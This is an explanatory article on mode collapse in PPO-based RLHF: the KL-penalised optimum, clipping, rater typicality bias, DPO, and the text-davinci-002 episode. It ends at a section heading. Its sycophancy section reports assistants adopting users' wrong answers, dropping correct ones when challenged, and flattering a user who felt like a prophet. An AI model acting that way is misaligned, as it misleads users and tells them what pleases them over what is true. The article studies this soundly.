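# Mode collapse in PPO-based RLHF and whether it causes sycophancy and echo chambers

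## Preference training and the meaning of mode collapse, sycophancy and echo chamber

Most chat assistants are trained partly on human judgments of their answers. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they would prefer, and developers adjust the assistant until its answers score well with that model. RLHF made language models far more useful, but researchers have also linked it to mode collapse, in which answers become less varied, and sycophancy, in which the assistant tends to agree with users who are wrong. Both bring to mind the phrase "echo chamber", but whether they are the same problem depends on how the training works and what each term means.

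### From pretraining to PPO

During pretraining, a language model learns from a large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over answers. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy.

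A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned one such model, GPT-3, into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on roughly 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a further 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers, which gave six to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a single score for each answer has to average over a fair amount of disagreement.

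The reward model turns these comparisons into scores. It usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as follows for a prompt x, two answers y₁ and y₂, and a score r:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

The probability that a labeler prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. With equal scores, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance with a gap of 1, and about 88% with a gap of 2. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make people's actual choices most probable. The formula doesn't distinguish a preference for accuracy from a preference for a pleasant tone, so anything that influenced the labelers can influence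 the score.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy π to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, averaged over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two distributions match. The coefficient β scales the penalty, so a small β means strong optimisation. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) uses β = 0.05. At that value, an answer that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12 points of reward.

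Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF that otherwise the reward model's score tends to keep climbing while the quality that people care about peaks and then declines. Second, the penalty should preserve variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, dispute this, arguing that the objective itself causes the collapse, whichever algorithm optimises it.

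Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm used in classic RLHF. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In each round, the current policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the KL penalty is subtracted from the scores. A learned value function estimates the expected result, and the advantage is the actual result minus this estimate. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one.

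PPO makes several passes over the same batch, which could change the policy a lot on little evidence, so it clips the change. It compares each token's new probability with its probability at the start of the round. Once the ratio leaves a band around 1, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further out no longer improves the objective. With that band, if training favours a token that started at 30%, there is no further gain from raising it above 36%. For a token that started at 1%, the gain stops at 1.2%, so a proportional band may put rare choices at a disadvantage. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty.

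The clip and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves. The clip compares the policy with itself at the start of each round, while the KL penalty compares it with the same reference model throughout. Over many rounds, small changes can add up and take the policy far from where it began.

PPO is one of several ways to use human comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Its loss, derived from the same KL-penalised objective, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged; it draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Kirk and colleagues ran it with N = 16 partly as a diagnostic, because an effect that appears under PPO but not under best-of-N with the same reward model suggests that the type of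 optimisation is the cause.

Newer pipelines combine these parts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open family of models. Two of its lines were trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The reinforcement learning stage used a variant of another algorithm, GRPO, with no KL penalty. A 2026 result about "post-training" may therefore concern a rather different procedure from the one used to train InstructGPT.

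### Mode collapse, entropy and diversity

A mode is a peak in a probability distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes mode collapse as a trained policy settling on a small subset of solutions when a problem has many of comparable quality. A model that stops giving wrong answers to sums also produces less varied output, but this isn't mode collapse, because the lost answers were worse than the ones that remain. A familiar example of mode collapse is ChatGPT repeating the same few jokes, and the essay *Generative AI mode collapse* adds the example of models that refuse to write poetry without rhyme.

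Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For answers with probabilities p it is H = −Σ p log p, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Suppose a user asks for a joke and the model has four equally good ones. If each has a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. If training moves the probabilities to 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of jokes, which drops from 4 to about 1.2. The chance that a user who asks twice gets the same joke both times rises from 25% to 94%, although all four jokes still have a nonzero probability.

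Entropy also helps explain the KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models (2025)* states that the negative of the KL divergence equals the policy's entropy plus the average log probability of its answers under the reference model. The penalty therefore encourages the policy to spread probability across answers and to favour those that were already likely under the reference model.

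Researchers can't list every possible answer to a real prompt, so they sample answers and compare them. Kirk and colleagues define within-prompt diversity (they say "per-input") as how much repeated answers to one prompt differ. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, measured the variety in each set of 16 and took the average. Across-prompt diversity is the variety in a set containing one answer to each of the 500 prompts. A model with one fixed, correct answer for each of 500 unrelated questions would have no within-prompt diversity but high across-prompt diversity. Opening every reply with the same phrase and using the same layout lowers across-prompt diversity.

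Measured diversity also depends on the metric, and different metrics can move in different directions. Kirk and colleagues counted distinct word sequences, compared meanings with a model that maps sentences to points in space, and counted how often answers contradicted or implied one another. Karouzos and colleagues found that the effective number of different meanings among 16 answers fell from about 3.4 in the base Olmo 3 model to about 1.8 after post-training, while variety of wording held steady or rose.

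Mode collapse is easily confused with "model collapse", which *ForTIFAI (2025)* defines as the gradual decay that occurs when a model's outputs pollute the training data of its successors. Over several generations, the rare parts of the original distribution disappear. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models (2026)* cites analyses in which the severity of this decay depends on strong assumptions, and *Technohybridism (2026)* cites a finding that it is avoidable when synthetic text accumulates alongside real data instead of replacing it. Model collapse requires a chain of models, whereas preference training can cause mode collapse in a single one. Even specialists mix up the names. EleutherAI, a research group, lists a paper on the diversity of fine-tuned models as *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, while the conference ICLR lists the same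 paper with "Mode Collapse" in the title.

### Kinds of sycophancy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use "sycophancy" to mean that a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways. A narrower sense, which is easier to test, is that the model agrees with a user's stated or implied view even when the facts or sound judgment contradict it. They examined five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found several forms of sycophancy.

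An assistant may adopt a wrong answer that the user has put into the prompt. When Sharma and colleagues had the user suggest an incorrect answer to a factual question while saying they were unsure, accuracy dropped by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most. In a related test, they asked for an analysis of John Donne's "Song" but attributed the poem to Sylvia Plath. An assistant that could name Donne when asked directly accepted the wrong attribution.

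A sycophantic model may also abandon a correct answer when a user questions it. When asked which country produced the most rice in 2020, GPT-4 correctly named China. The user gave no new information, replying only, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 then apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions in this test.

The remaining kind of sycophancy is flattery or validation, which may involve no factual question. Lambert recounts an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI shipped on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. When a user said they felt like "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful". Milder versions are common. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants praised the same argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it.

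These behaviours need not share a mechanism. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing (2025)* separates sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise, such as telling someone who has asked for 18 − 12 that they are brilliant. It also restricts its tests to questions the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. That restriction seems right for factual cases, because a model that repeats a user's error may be unable to produce the right answer. A model should also change its answer when the user makes a good point.

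Preference training may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pretrained models show it too. They read the evidence at the time as showing that RLHF had not cured sycophancy and had amplified it in some cases, but that it was unclear how much RLHF caused it.

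### Three things called an echo chamber

In ordinary speech, an echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet opinions they already hold. With language models, the phrase covers three situations, two of which are close to opposites. Suppose one user favours rent control, another opposes it, and both ask an assistant whether it works. If the assistant gives each user a case for their own side, it creates an echo chamber in the strict sense, because both users meet less disagreement than they otherwise would. The near-opposite is homogenisation, in which both users receive the same paragraph with the same examples. At least one of them may read something unwelcome, but the public as a whole gets only one account of the issue.

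Low within-prompt diversity is compatible with both echo-chambering, which requires answers that change with the user's opinion, and homogenisation, which requires answers that stay the same. The user's stated opinion is part of the prompt, so a model that gives nearly the same reply every time to the same prompt can still give opposite replies to two users with opposing opinions. A model can also show echo-chambering and homogenisation together by giving those users opposite verdicts in otherwise identical prose.

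The phrase can also refer to a feedback loop in which people put a model's answers into essays, reports and posts, readers pick up their views and wording, and developers collect the text to train the next model. *Technohybridism* distinguishes a closed technical loop, in which models train on model output, from an open social loop, in which machine-written text persists only if people or institutions select it. Model collapse occurs in the technical loop. The social loop can change how a community writes without anyone retraining a model.

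The question is whether the narrowing that accompanies preference training causes assistants to agree with users who are wrong, and so to create echo chambers, and how much of either effect is due to PPO in particular. One view is that narrowing causes sycophancy, because a policy that concentrates on a few answers comes to concentrate on agreement. A second view is that sycophancy originates in biased preference data and optimisation amplifies it, as the title of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests. A third view is that narrowing and sycophancy are separate effects that arise in the same training, so either could grow or shrink without the other.

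## Why optimising a learned reward concentrates a model's answers

For any single prompt, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective can be derived algebraically. With the settings developers usually choose, this policy can concentrate its probability on far fewer answers than the reference model does, even if the reward model is perfect and the optimisation is exact. PPO can narrow the answers further during training, and raters' preference for conventional text adds to the effect.

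### The policy that maximises the objective

Fix a prompt and write r(y) for the reward of an answer y. Taking a factor of −β out of the objective turns it into a single average over the policy's own answers:

−β · E[log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

The product π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. It doesn't add up to 1 over all answers, but dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

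π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective equals −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z. The second term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*, and raising it brings the policy closer to π* in KL divergence.

Z is the same for every answer, so it cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities:

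π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β]

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; preprint of GX-Chen et al., 2026) uses this ratio to work out when the optimum keeps several good answers and when it keeps only one.

If the reference model gives two answers the same probability, the ratio of their probabilities after optimisation grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer e¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the other, a factor of more than 10⁴³. Learned reward models score answers on a continuous scale, so two equally good answers hardly ever receive exactly the same score. A small error in the reward model is then enough to make one far more probable than the other.

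If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. An answer that was 15 times as likely as an equally good alternative is still 15 times as likely at the optimum. Equal rewards are typical of tasks with checkable answers, where every correct solution scores 1. On these tasks, weakening the penalty doesn't make an unusual correct solution more likely relative to a common one, even if the solution is unusual only because supervised fine-tuning made it rare.

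β decides the outcome when the rarer answer has the higher reward. The two answers are then equally likely at exactly one value:

β = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

In a simulated example from the preprint, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one a reward of 1. Their log probabilities under the reference model are −4.05 and −5.95, so the common answer starts out 6.7 times as likely. The balancing value of β, at which both answers are equally likely at the optimum, is 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. At β = 0.15, the common answer is still 1.3 times as likely as the rarer one at the optimum. At β = 0.10, the rarer answer is 1.8 times as likely as the common one, and at β = 0.01, about ten billion times as likely. Each pair of answers has its own balancing value, so no single β can make a large set of good answers equally likely.

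### Raters who split 60 to 40

The same formula applies when raters disagree. Suppose a user asks where to go on holiday, and the reference model suggests the coast and the mountains equally often. If 60% of raters prefer the coast answer and 40% prefer the mountain answer, then under the Bradley-Terry model the exponential of the reward gap equals the odds, 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The optimal policy's odds of suggesting the coast over the mountains are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β.

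| β | Coast to mountains at the optimum | Share of answers suggesting the mountains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 3,300 to 1 | 0.03% |

The policy reproduces the raters' split at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 a user would have to ask about 59 times, on average, to get the mountains. The reward model in this example matches the raters' preferences exactly, so more data or a better fit wouldn't change the result.

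Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general version for two outcomes. If a share p of raters prefers answer y to the alternative, the optimal policy gives y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · p^(1/β). They say β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1, which raises each share to a power between 10 and 100. With an 80–20 split and β = 0.1, the majority's answer gets 99.9999% of the probability. The proposition covers both RLHF and DPO.

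These figures depend on the scale of the rewards. Halving β has the same effect on the optimum as doubling every reward, so rescaling the scores before reinforcement learning changes the effect of a given β. The 58 to 1 ratio in the table assumes the scale that the Bradley-Terry fit produces.

Training may also never reach the optimum. The formula gives the direction in which the objective pushes a model, but how far the model moves has to be measured. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a learned reward model, the average number of distinct kinds of answer went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one policy-gradient algorithm and to 3.88 with another. Both changes were within the margin of error.

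Amplifying a majority may not always be a fault. If the question has a correct answer and 40% of the raters made a mistake, a policy that favours the correct answer 58 to 1 is better than one that favours it 60 to 40. Slocum and colleagues accept this point, noting that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, the public dataset they used, and that much of that disagreement is probably noise. A policy that exaggerates the majority then filters out some of the errors, as a majority vote would. In their experiments, quality began to fall when they moved the policy too far towards reproducing the raters' split.

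The harm is clearer when the split reflects real differences of opinion or several workable methods. Slocum and colleagues describe a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic methods (reasoning directly about the figure) and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates lead to the solution, a model at the β = 0.1 optimum, whose reference model uses both equally, would fail on nearly all of its attempts because it would use synthetic methods. Word choice can become concentrated in the same way. Raters may be almost indifferent between two synonyms, but a slight preference for one is enough to make a model at the optimum use it nearly every time.

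### Preference collapse

The holiday example assumed that the reference model gives all valid answers equal probability, but real language models don't. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption. They call a policy "preference matching" if it gives each answer a probability proportional to exp r(y), so that it reproduces the reward model's preferences. Standard RLHF produces such a policy when β = 1 and the reference model gives all valid answers equal probability.

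Suppose the reference model suggests the mountains 90% of the time, while 60% of raters prefer the coast. With β = 1, the optimal policy suggests the coast only about 14% of the time, because the reference model's 9-to-1 odds for the mountains outweigh the raters' preference. With β = 0.1, optimisation amplifies the raters' preference to odds of 58 to 1, which raises the coast to 86.5%. A β of about 0.16 would match the raters' 60–40 split for this prompt, but another prompt would need a different value.

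As the reference model's probability for one of the two answers approaches 1, the optimum's probability for that answer does too, for any fixed β and whatever the raters prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. It can occur even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family (the f-divergences) doesn't remove it, and stopping training early only reduces it, because the target itself is biased.

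Xiao and colleagues tested whether such lopsided reference models exist. Using Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, they sampled two answers to each prompt and calculated the probability of one relative to the other. Under the reference model, the result was very often close to 0 or 1, whereas the reward model's preferences were spread between the two. They suspect length is the reason. Because token probabilities multiply, an answer's probability shrinks roughly exponentially as it gets longer, so two answers of different lengths can easily have very different probabilities.

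That explanation also weakens the experiment as evidence that opinions disappear. The probability that a model expresses an opinion is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of wording it. A model may assign a much higher probability to one 50-word argument for the coast than to one 200-word argument for the mountains and still recommend both places equally often. The algebra of preference collapse is sound, but comparing pairs of exact texts probably overstates how often whole viewpoints are at risk of disappearing.

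Both papers attribute the concentration of answers to the KL penalty, although removing it would make the problem worse. Xiao and colleagues prove that without any regularisation, the optimal policy always gives the highest-reward answer, so a 51 to 49 split in preferences becomes a 100 to 0 split in answers. The penalty's coefficient, β, scales both the incentive for entropy and the pull towards the reference model. A developer who lowers β to let the reward count for more therefore also weakens the incentive to keep answers varied. The remedies in both papers start by treating entropy separately.

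### Is reverse KL "mode-seeking"?

A common explanation for the lack of diversity is that RLHF uses the wrong kind of KL divergence. Its penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is a reverse KL because it averages over the policy's own answers. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL, which averages over the other distribution, as mass-covering.

The textbook example fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, which no single bell curve can match. Reverse KL heavily penalises any probability that the curve places in the gap between the peaks, so the best fit sits on one peak and misses the other. Forward KL penalises the curve for missing either peak, so the best fit stretches across both.

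GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast disappears when the model is flexible enough to have two peaks, because it can then match the target exactly and both divergences are zero. Maximising the RLHF objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL between the policy and π*, so a flexible policy ends up with as many peaks as π* has. If π* has one peak, as it often does when β is small, a perfect optimiser will produce a policy with one peak.

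Switching the penalty to forward KL changes the formula for π* to β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This optimum can also have one peak or several, depending on β, the rewards and the reference model. The direction of the penalty still has some influence. According to the abstract of the 2026 version by GX-Chen et al., the regulariser affects both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises.

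The mode-seeking account does hold when the policy can't represent its target. GX-Chen and colleagues count large language models as flexible distributions, which seems reasonable for one prompt at a time. It is less certain for a small model, or when training adjusts only a few parameters that must work for thousands of different prompts. Something similar can happen during training, because an algorithm that learns only from the policy's own answers gets no information about good answers the policy has stopped producing.

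### Early leads grow during training

PPO never calculates π*. It learns only from the answers it samples, so an answer that is never sampled gets no direct reinforcement. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows how this works for the basic policy gradient, which PPO refines. If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and there is no KL penalty, the training loss is the same as for supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers that the model has just produced. The model therefore trains far more on a good answer it already gives often than on an equally good one it rarely gives.

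*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* puts this into an equation. It strips the problem down to a policy that chooses directly among a fixed set of outcomes, using one adjustable score per outcome. Let p be an outcome's current probability and a its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. If training follows the exact gradient, then for any two outcomes i and j:

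d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Suppose two good answers with a reward of 1 have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and the remaining 50% goes to answers with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.5, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.5. The more common one gets an upward push of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the other gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Both gain probability relative to the bad answers, but the first also gains relative to the second, although they are equally good. Its larger probability then leads to a larger push in the next step.

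A small experiment in the same paper shows the effect. A policy moves through a grid towards one of two end points, A and B, which give the same reward. There are 35 paths to A and 7 to B. The policy was trained with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. It reached both end points early in training, but by the end nearly 100% of samples went to A, despite an entropy bonus. If all 42 paths had stayed equally likely, only 83% would have gone there. In language, an answer with many possible wordings may have a similar advantage.

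The paper calls collapse inevitable, which is too strong for RLHF because its proof covers only the expected reward. With a KL penalty, the objective has the optimum π*, which can give several answers a substantial probability, and the penalty pulls harder as the policy moves away from the reference model. Under the equation itself, the most probable answer also gains more and more slowly when the best answers have equal rewards, because their advantages shrink towards zero as the bad answers disappear.

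Wang and colleagues show that diversity can keep falling even after the policy stops making mistakes. They trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points and counted how many distinct correct routes it produced in 100 attempts at the same journey. Without a KL penalty, accuracy on the training journeys reached 100%, but the number of routes kept falling until the model produced just one per journey. Further training then also lowered its accuracy on new journeys. With a penalty, the model kept more routes but lost some accuracy.

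Random drift causes this late decline. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, each time the model samples a correct route, training makes that route more likely. On average this leaves the balance between correct routes unchanged, but by chance one route is sampled slightly more than its share, which makes it more likely to be sampled again. PPO should be less prone to this drift because it subtracts an expected score before updating, so equally good answers have advantages close to zero. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes the same situation in GRPO, where a prompt with uniformly good answers leaves no signal for an update. However, a learned reward model seldom gives two answers exactly the same score, so PPO nearly always has some difference to amplify.

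Training can also depart from the optimum in a full-sized language model. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary training runs settled on a single number. Most settled on 1, which the reference model already favoured, and a lopsided π* might explain those runs. It can't explain any run that settled on 2, because with equal rewards π* never favours the answer that the reference model makes less likely. Luck early in training probably decided such runs.

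### PPO's clip holds back rare tokens

PPO's clip also favours likely tokens, because it usually stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 20% of its starting value in a round. *DAPO* (2025), which presents an open-source system for reinforcement learning on language models, compares tokens that start at 1% and 90%. The rare token gets no further reward for rising above 1.2%. The common token's limit would be 108%, which is higher than any possible probability, so it can rise to 99.9% without being clipped.

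If each round ended exactly at the limit, a token would need about 22 successful rounds to climb from 1% to 50%. It would also have to appear in the samples each round, which is unlikely at the start. The lower limit offers some protection by slowing a token's fall in the same way.

The DAPO team noticed the problem in early runs with standard PPO and GRPO. Entropy fell quickly, and for some prompts the sampled answers were nearly identical. They raised the upper clipping limit and left the lower one alone, because a wider lower limit could push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. Entropy and the variety of samples rose. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the same change helped retain entropy and reduced premature mode collapse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes opposite effects to the two limits.

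Entropy rose when one of the clip's limits was raised, which is fairly direct evidence that the clip contributes to the narrowing. How much it contributes in classic RLHF is less clear, because DAPO and *Scaling Up RL* concern reasoning tasks, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* notes that DAPO also drops the KL penalty. Classic RLHF keeps this penalty, which pulls rare tokens back towards their reference probabilities and may partly offset the clip's effect.

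### Entropy falls as reward rises

In the simplified model of outcomes and scores, entropy changes at a rate equal to minus the covariance between log p and p · a, taken over the policy's own answers. Entropy therefore falls when the updates most strongly favour answers that are already likely, though it can rise when a rare answer is unusually good. After the first stage of training, most good answers are already likely, so updates that raise the average reward also tend to reduce entropy.

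Work on reasoning models supports this account. According to *PEAR* (2025), Cui and colleagues found that same year that updates to tokens with both a high probability and a high advantage systematically reduce entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tracked entropy in models whose answers a program can check. Entropy fell for both responses and prompts, and it fell faster for prompts that resembled the training tasks. Models that lost more entropy were also more poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right. Slocum and colleagues expect RLHF to cause poor calibration too, since a policy close to π* is confident about nearly everything.

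All of this evidence comes from verifiable rewards, and only part of it is likely to carry over to learned ones. The mechanism should be the same, because the covariance doesn't depend on where the rewards come from, but the effect may be larger or smaller. A program that marks answers right or wrong gives many answers the same reward, and the pressure fades once the model answers correctly. A learned reward model still gives good answers slightly different scores, so the pressure can continue. But classic RLHF includes a KL penalty that some reasoning pipelines leave out, so the policy's entropy should settle near that of π* rather than continue towards zero. A curve relating entropy to accuracy in mathematics therefore can't predict how much variety a chat assistant will lose.

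### Raters prefer typical text

Raters may themselves prefer conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that raters tended to favour answers to which a base model, before any fine-tuning, assigns a higher probability, even when the answers were matched on correctness. This preference is known as typicality bias. Without the matching, raters might have favoured the more probable answers simply because they were better.

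A reward model that learns the raters' choices perfectly will learn this bias too. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality q(y) plus a bonus of α · log π_ref(y) for being typical, with the reference model standing in for the base model. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

The bonus sharpens the reference model's distribution by an amount that depends on α relative to β. If α = 0.1, for example, and one of two equally good answers is ten times as probable as the other under the reference model, raters would choose the more probable one about 56% of the time. That preference would be hard to notice in any single comparison. But with β = 0.1 the exponent is 2, so the optimum turns a ratio of 10 to 1 into 100 to 1. With β = 0.05 the ratio becomes 1,000 to 1.

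The earlier results do not explain why optimisation would narrow a choice between equally good answers, but typicality bias can. If those answers earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratios between them and narrows no further. If raters slightly prefer typical text, the more conventional answers earn higher rewards, and the optimum shifts probability towards the most conventional one. The same algebra applies to any other preference that raters share, including a preference for answers that agree with the user.

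*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that these mechanisms persist as preference data grows. It also warns that collapse is not certain, because some models on some datasets can produce more varied outputs than the distribution they are meant to match, as measured by how similar the outputs are to one another.

### What PPO shares with DPO

DPO's loss comes from the same optimum. For a pair of answers, DPO adjusts the policy until this quantity matches the log odds of the raters' choices:

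β · [log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂))]

In the holiday example, the log odds are log 1.5 and the reference term is zero, so β = 0.1 again gives odds of 58 to 1. DPO therefore shares with PPO-based RLHF the exponential sharpening, the dependence on the reference model and any typicality bias in the data.

DPO may be more prone to extremes in one respect. A preference dataset often contains only one judgment for each pair, so the observed split is 100 to 0. For such a pair on its own, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, so no finite gap is optimal. A reward model's loss on the same judgments also keeps falling as the gap between its scores widens, but the scores are finite when training ends, so the gap between the two answers at π* is finite too.

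DPO has no clip, and it lacks the feedback from sampling because its training pairs stay fixed as the policy changes. Neither feature is unique to PPO, since any method that learns from the policy's own samples can amplify early leads, and GRPO uses the same kind of clip. If sampling and clipping were the main causes of narrowing, PPO should reduce diversity clearly more than DPO when both start from the same model and learn from the same preferences. A similar loss of diversity under both methods would suggest that the main causes are the objective, the reference model and the raters.

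## How much outputs narrow, and at which stage of training

Assistants give measurably less varied answers than the pretrained models they started from. Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint for each training stage, lost about two thirds of its variety in meaning without any PPO, and the largest share of that loss came from supervised fine-tuning. PPO can add to the loss, as it did in an earlier experiment where it narrowed summaries further than supervised fine-tuning already had. PPO's reputation as the main cause comes partly from a mistake in 2022 about how OpenAI had trained one of its models.

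### The text-davinci-002 episode

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by a researcher writing as Janus, compared two OpenAI models: davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, and text-davinci-002, a later model tuned to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, that there was no one answer to the question, and often gave single tokens a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

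Janus argued that training had done more to text-davinci-002 than sharpen the base model's probabilities. Raising the sampling temperature evens out the probabilities, so it should undo simple sharpening. But a temperature of 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it left the usual template. Janus also rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue. It usually returned to nearly the same ending, that each individual must decide whether bugs are real. The collapse depended on the prompt, though. When the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, the model's random numbers were distributed fairly evenly.

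Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and added a correction. OpenAI had said only that its deployed InstructGPT models were trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method. It later emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, a form of supervised training. The observations therefore show that a model can collapse on some prompts without PPO. Janus still thought RLHF could also cause collapse, and pointed to an OpenAI summarisation model that had been over-optimised for its reward until it wrote every summary to one template, including the same spelling mistakes.

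*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a follow-up from the same company, Conjecture, tested the RLHF explanation more directly. It compared the base model code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, and the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy across four random-number prompts. The follow-up also retried a story that text-davinci-002 had kept ending by having the narrator leave. The older base model, davinci, had a character leave in six of its first ten attempts, so the repeated ending was weak evidence that tuning had an effect.

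Most of these tests measured the entropy of a single number, and a reader objected that this misses sameness across whole answers. A model can vary its wording and still end every story at a wedding party, an ending seen in an RLHF-trained model. The same reader had found that text-davinci-003 wrote much less varied poems than text-davinci-002. The distinction matters because *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based training affect the diversity of token predictions and of complete outputs differently. OpenAI also hadn't published full training details for its models, so a difference between two of them can't be attributed to the training algorithm.

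### PPO compared with supervised fine-tuning

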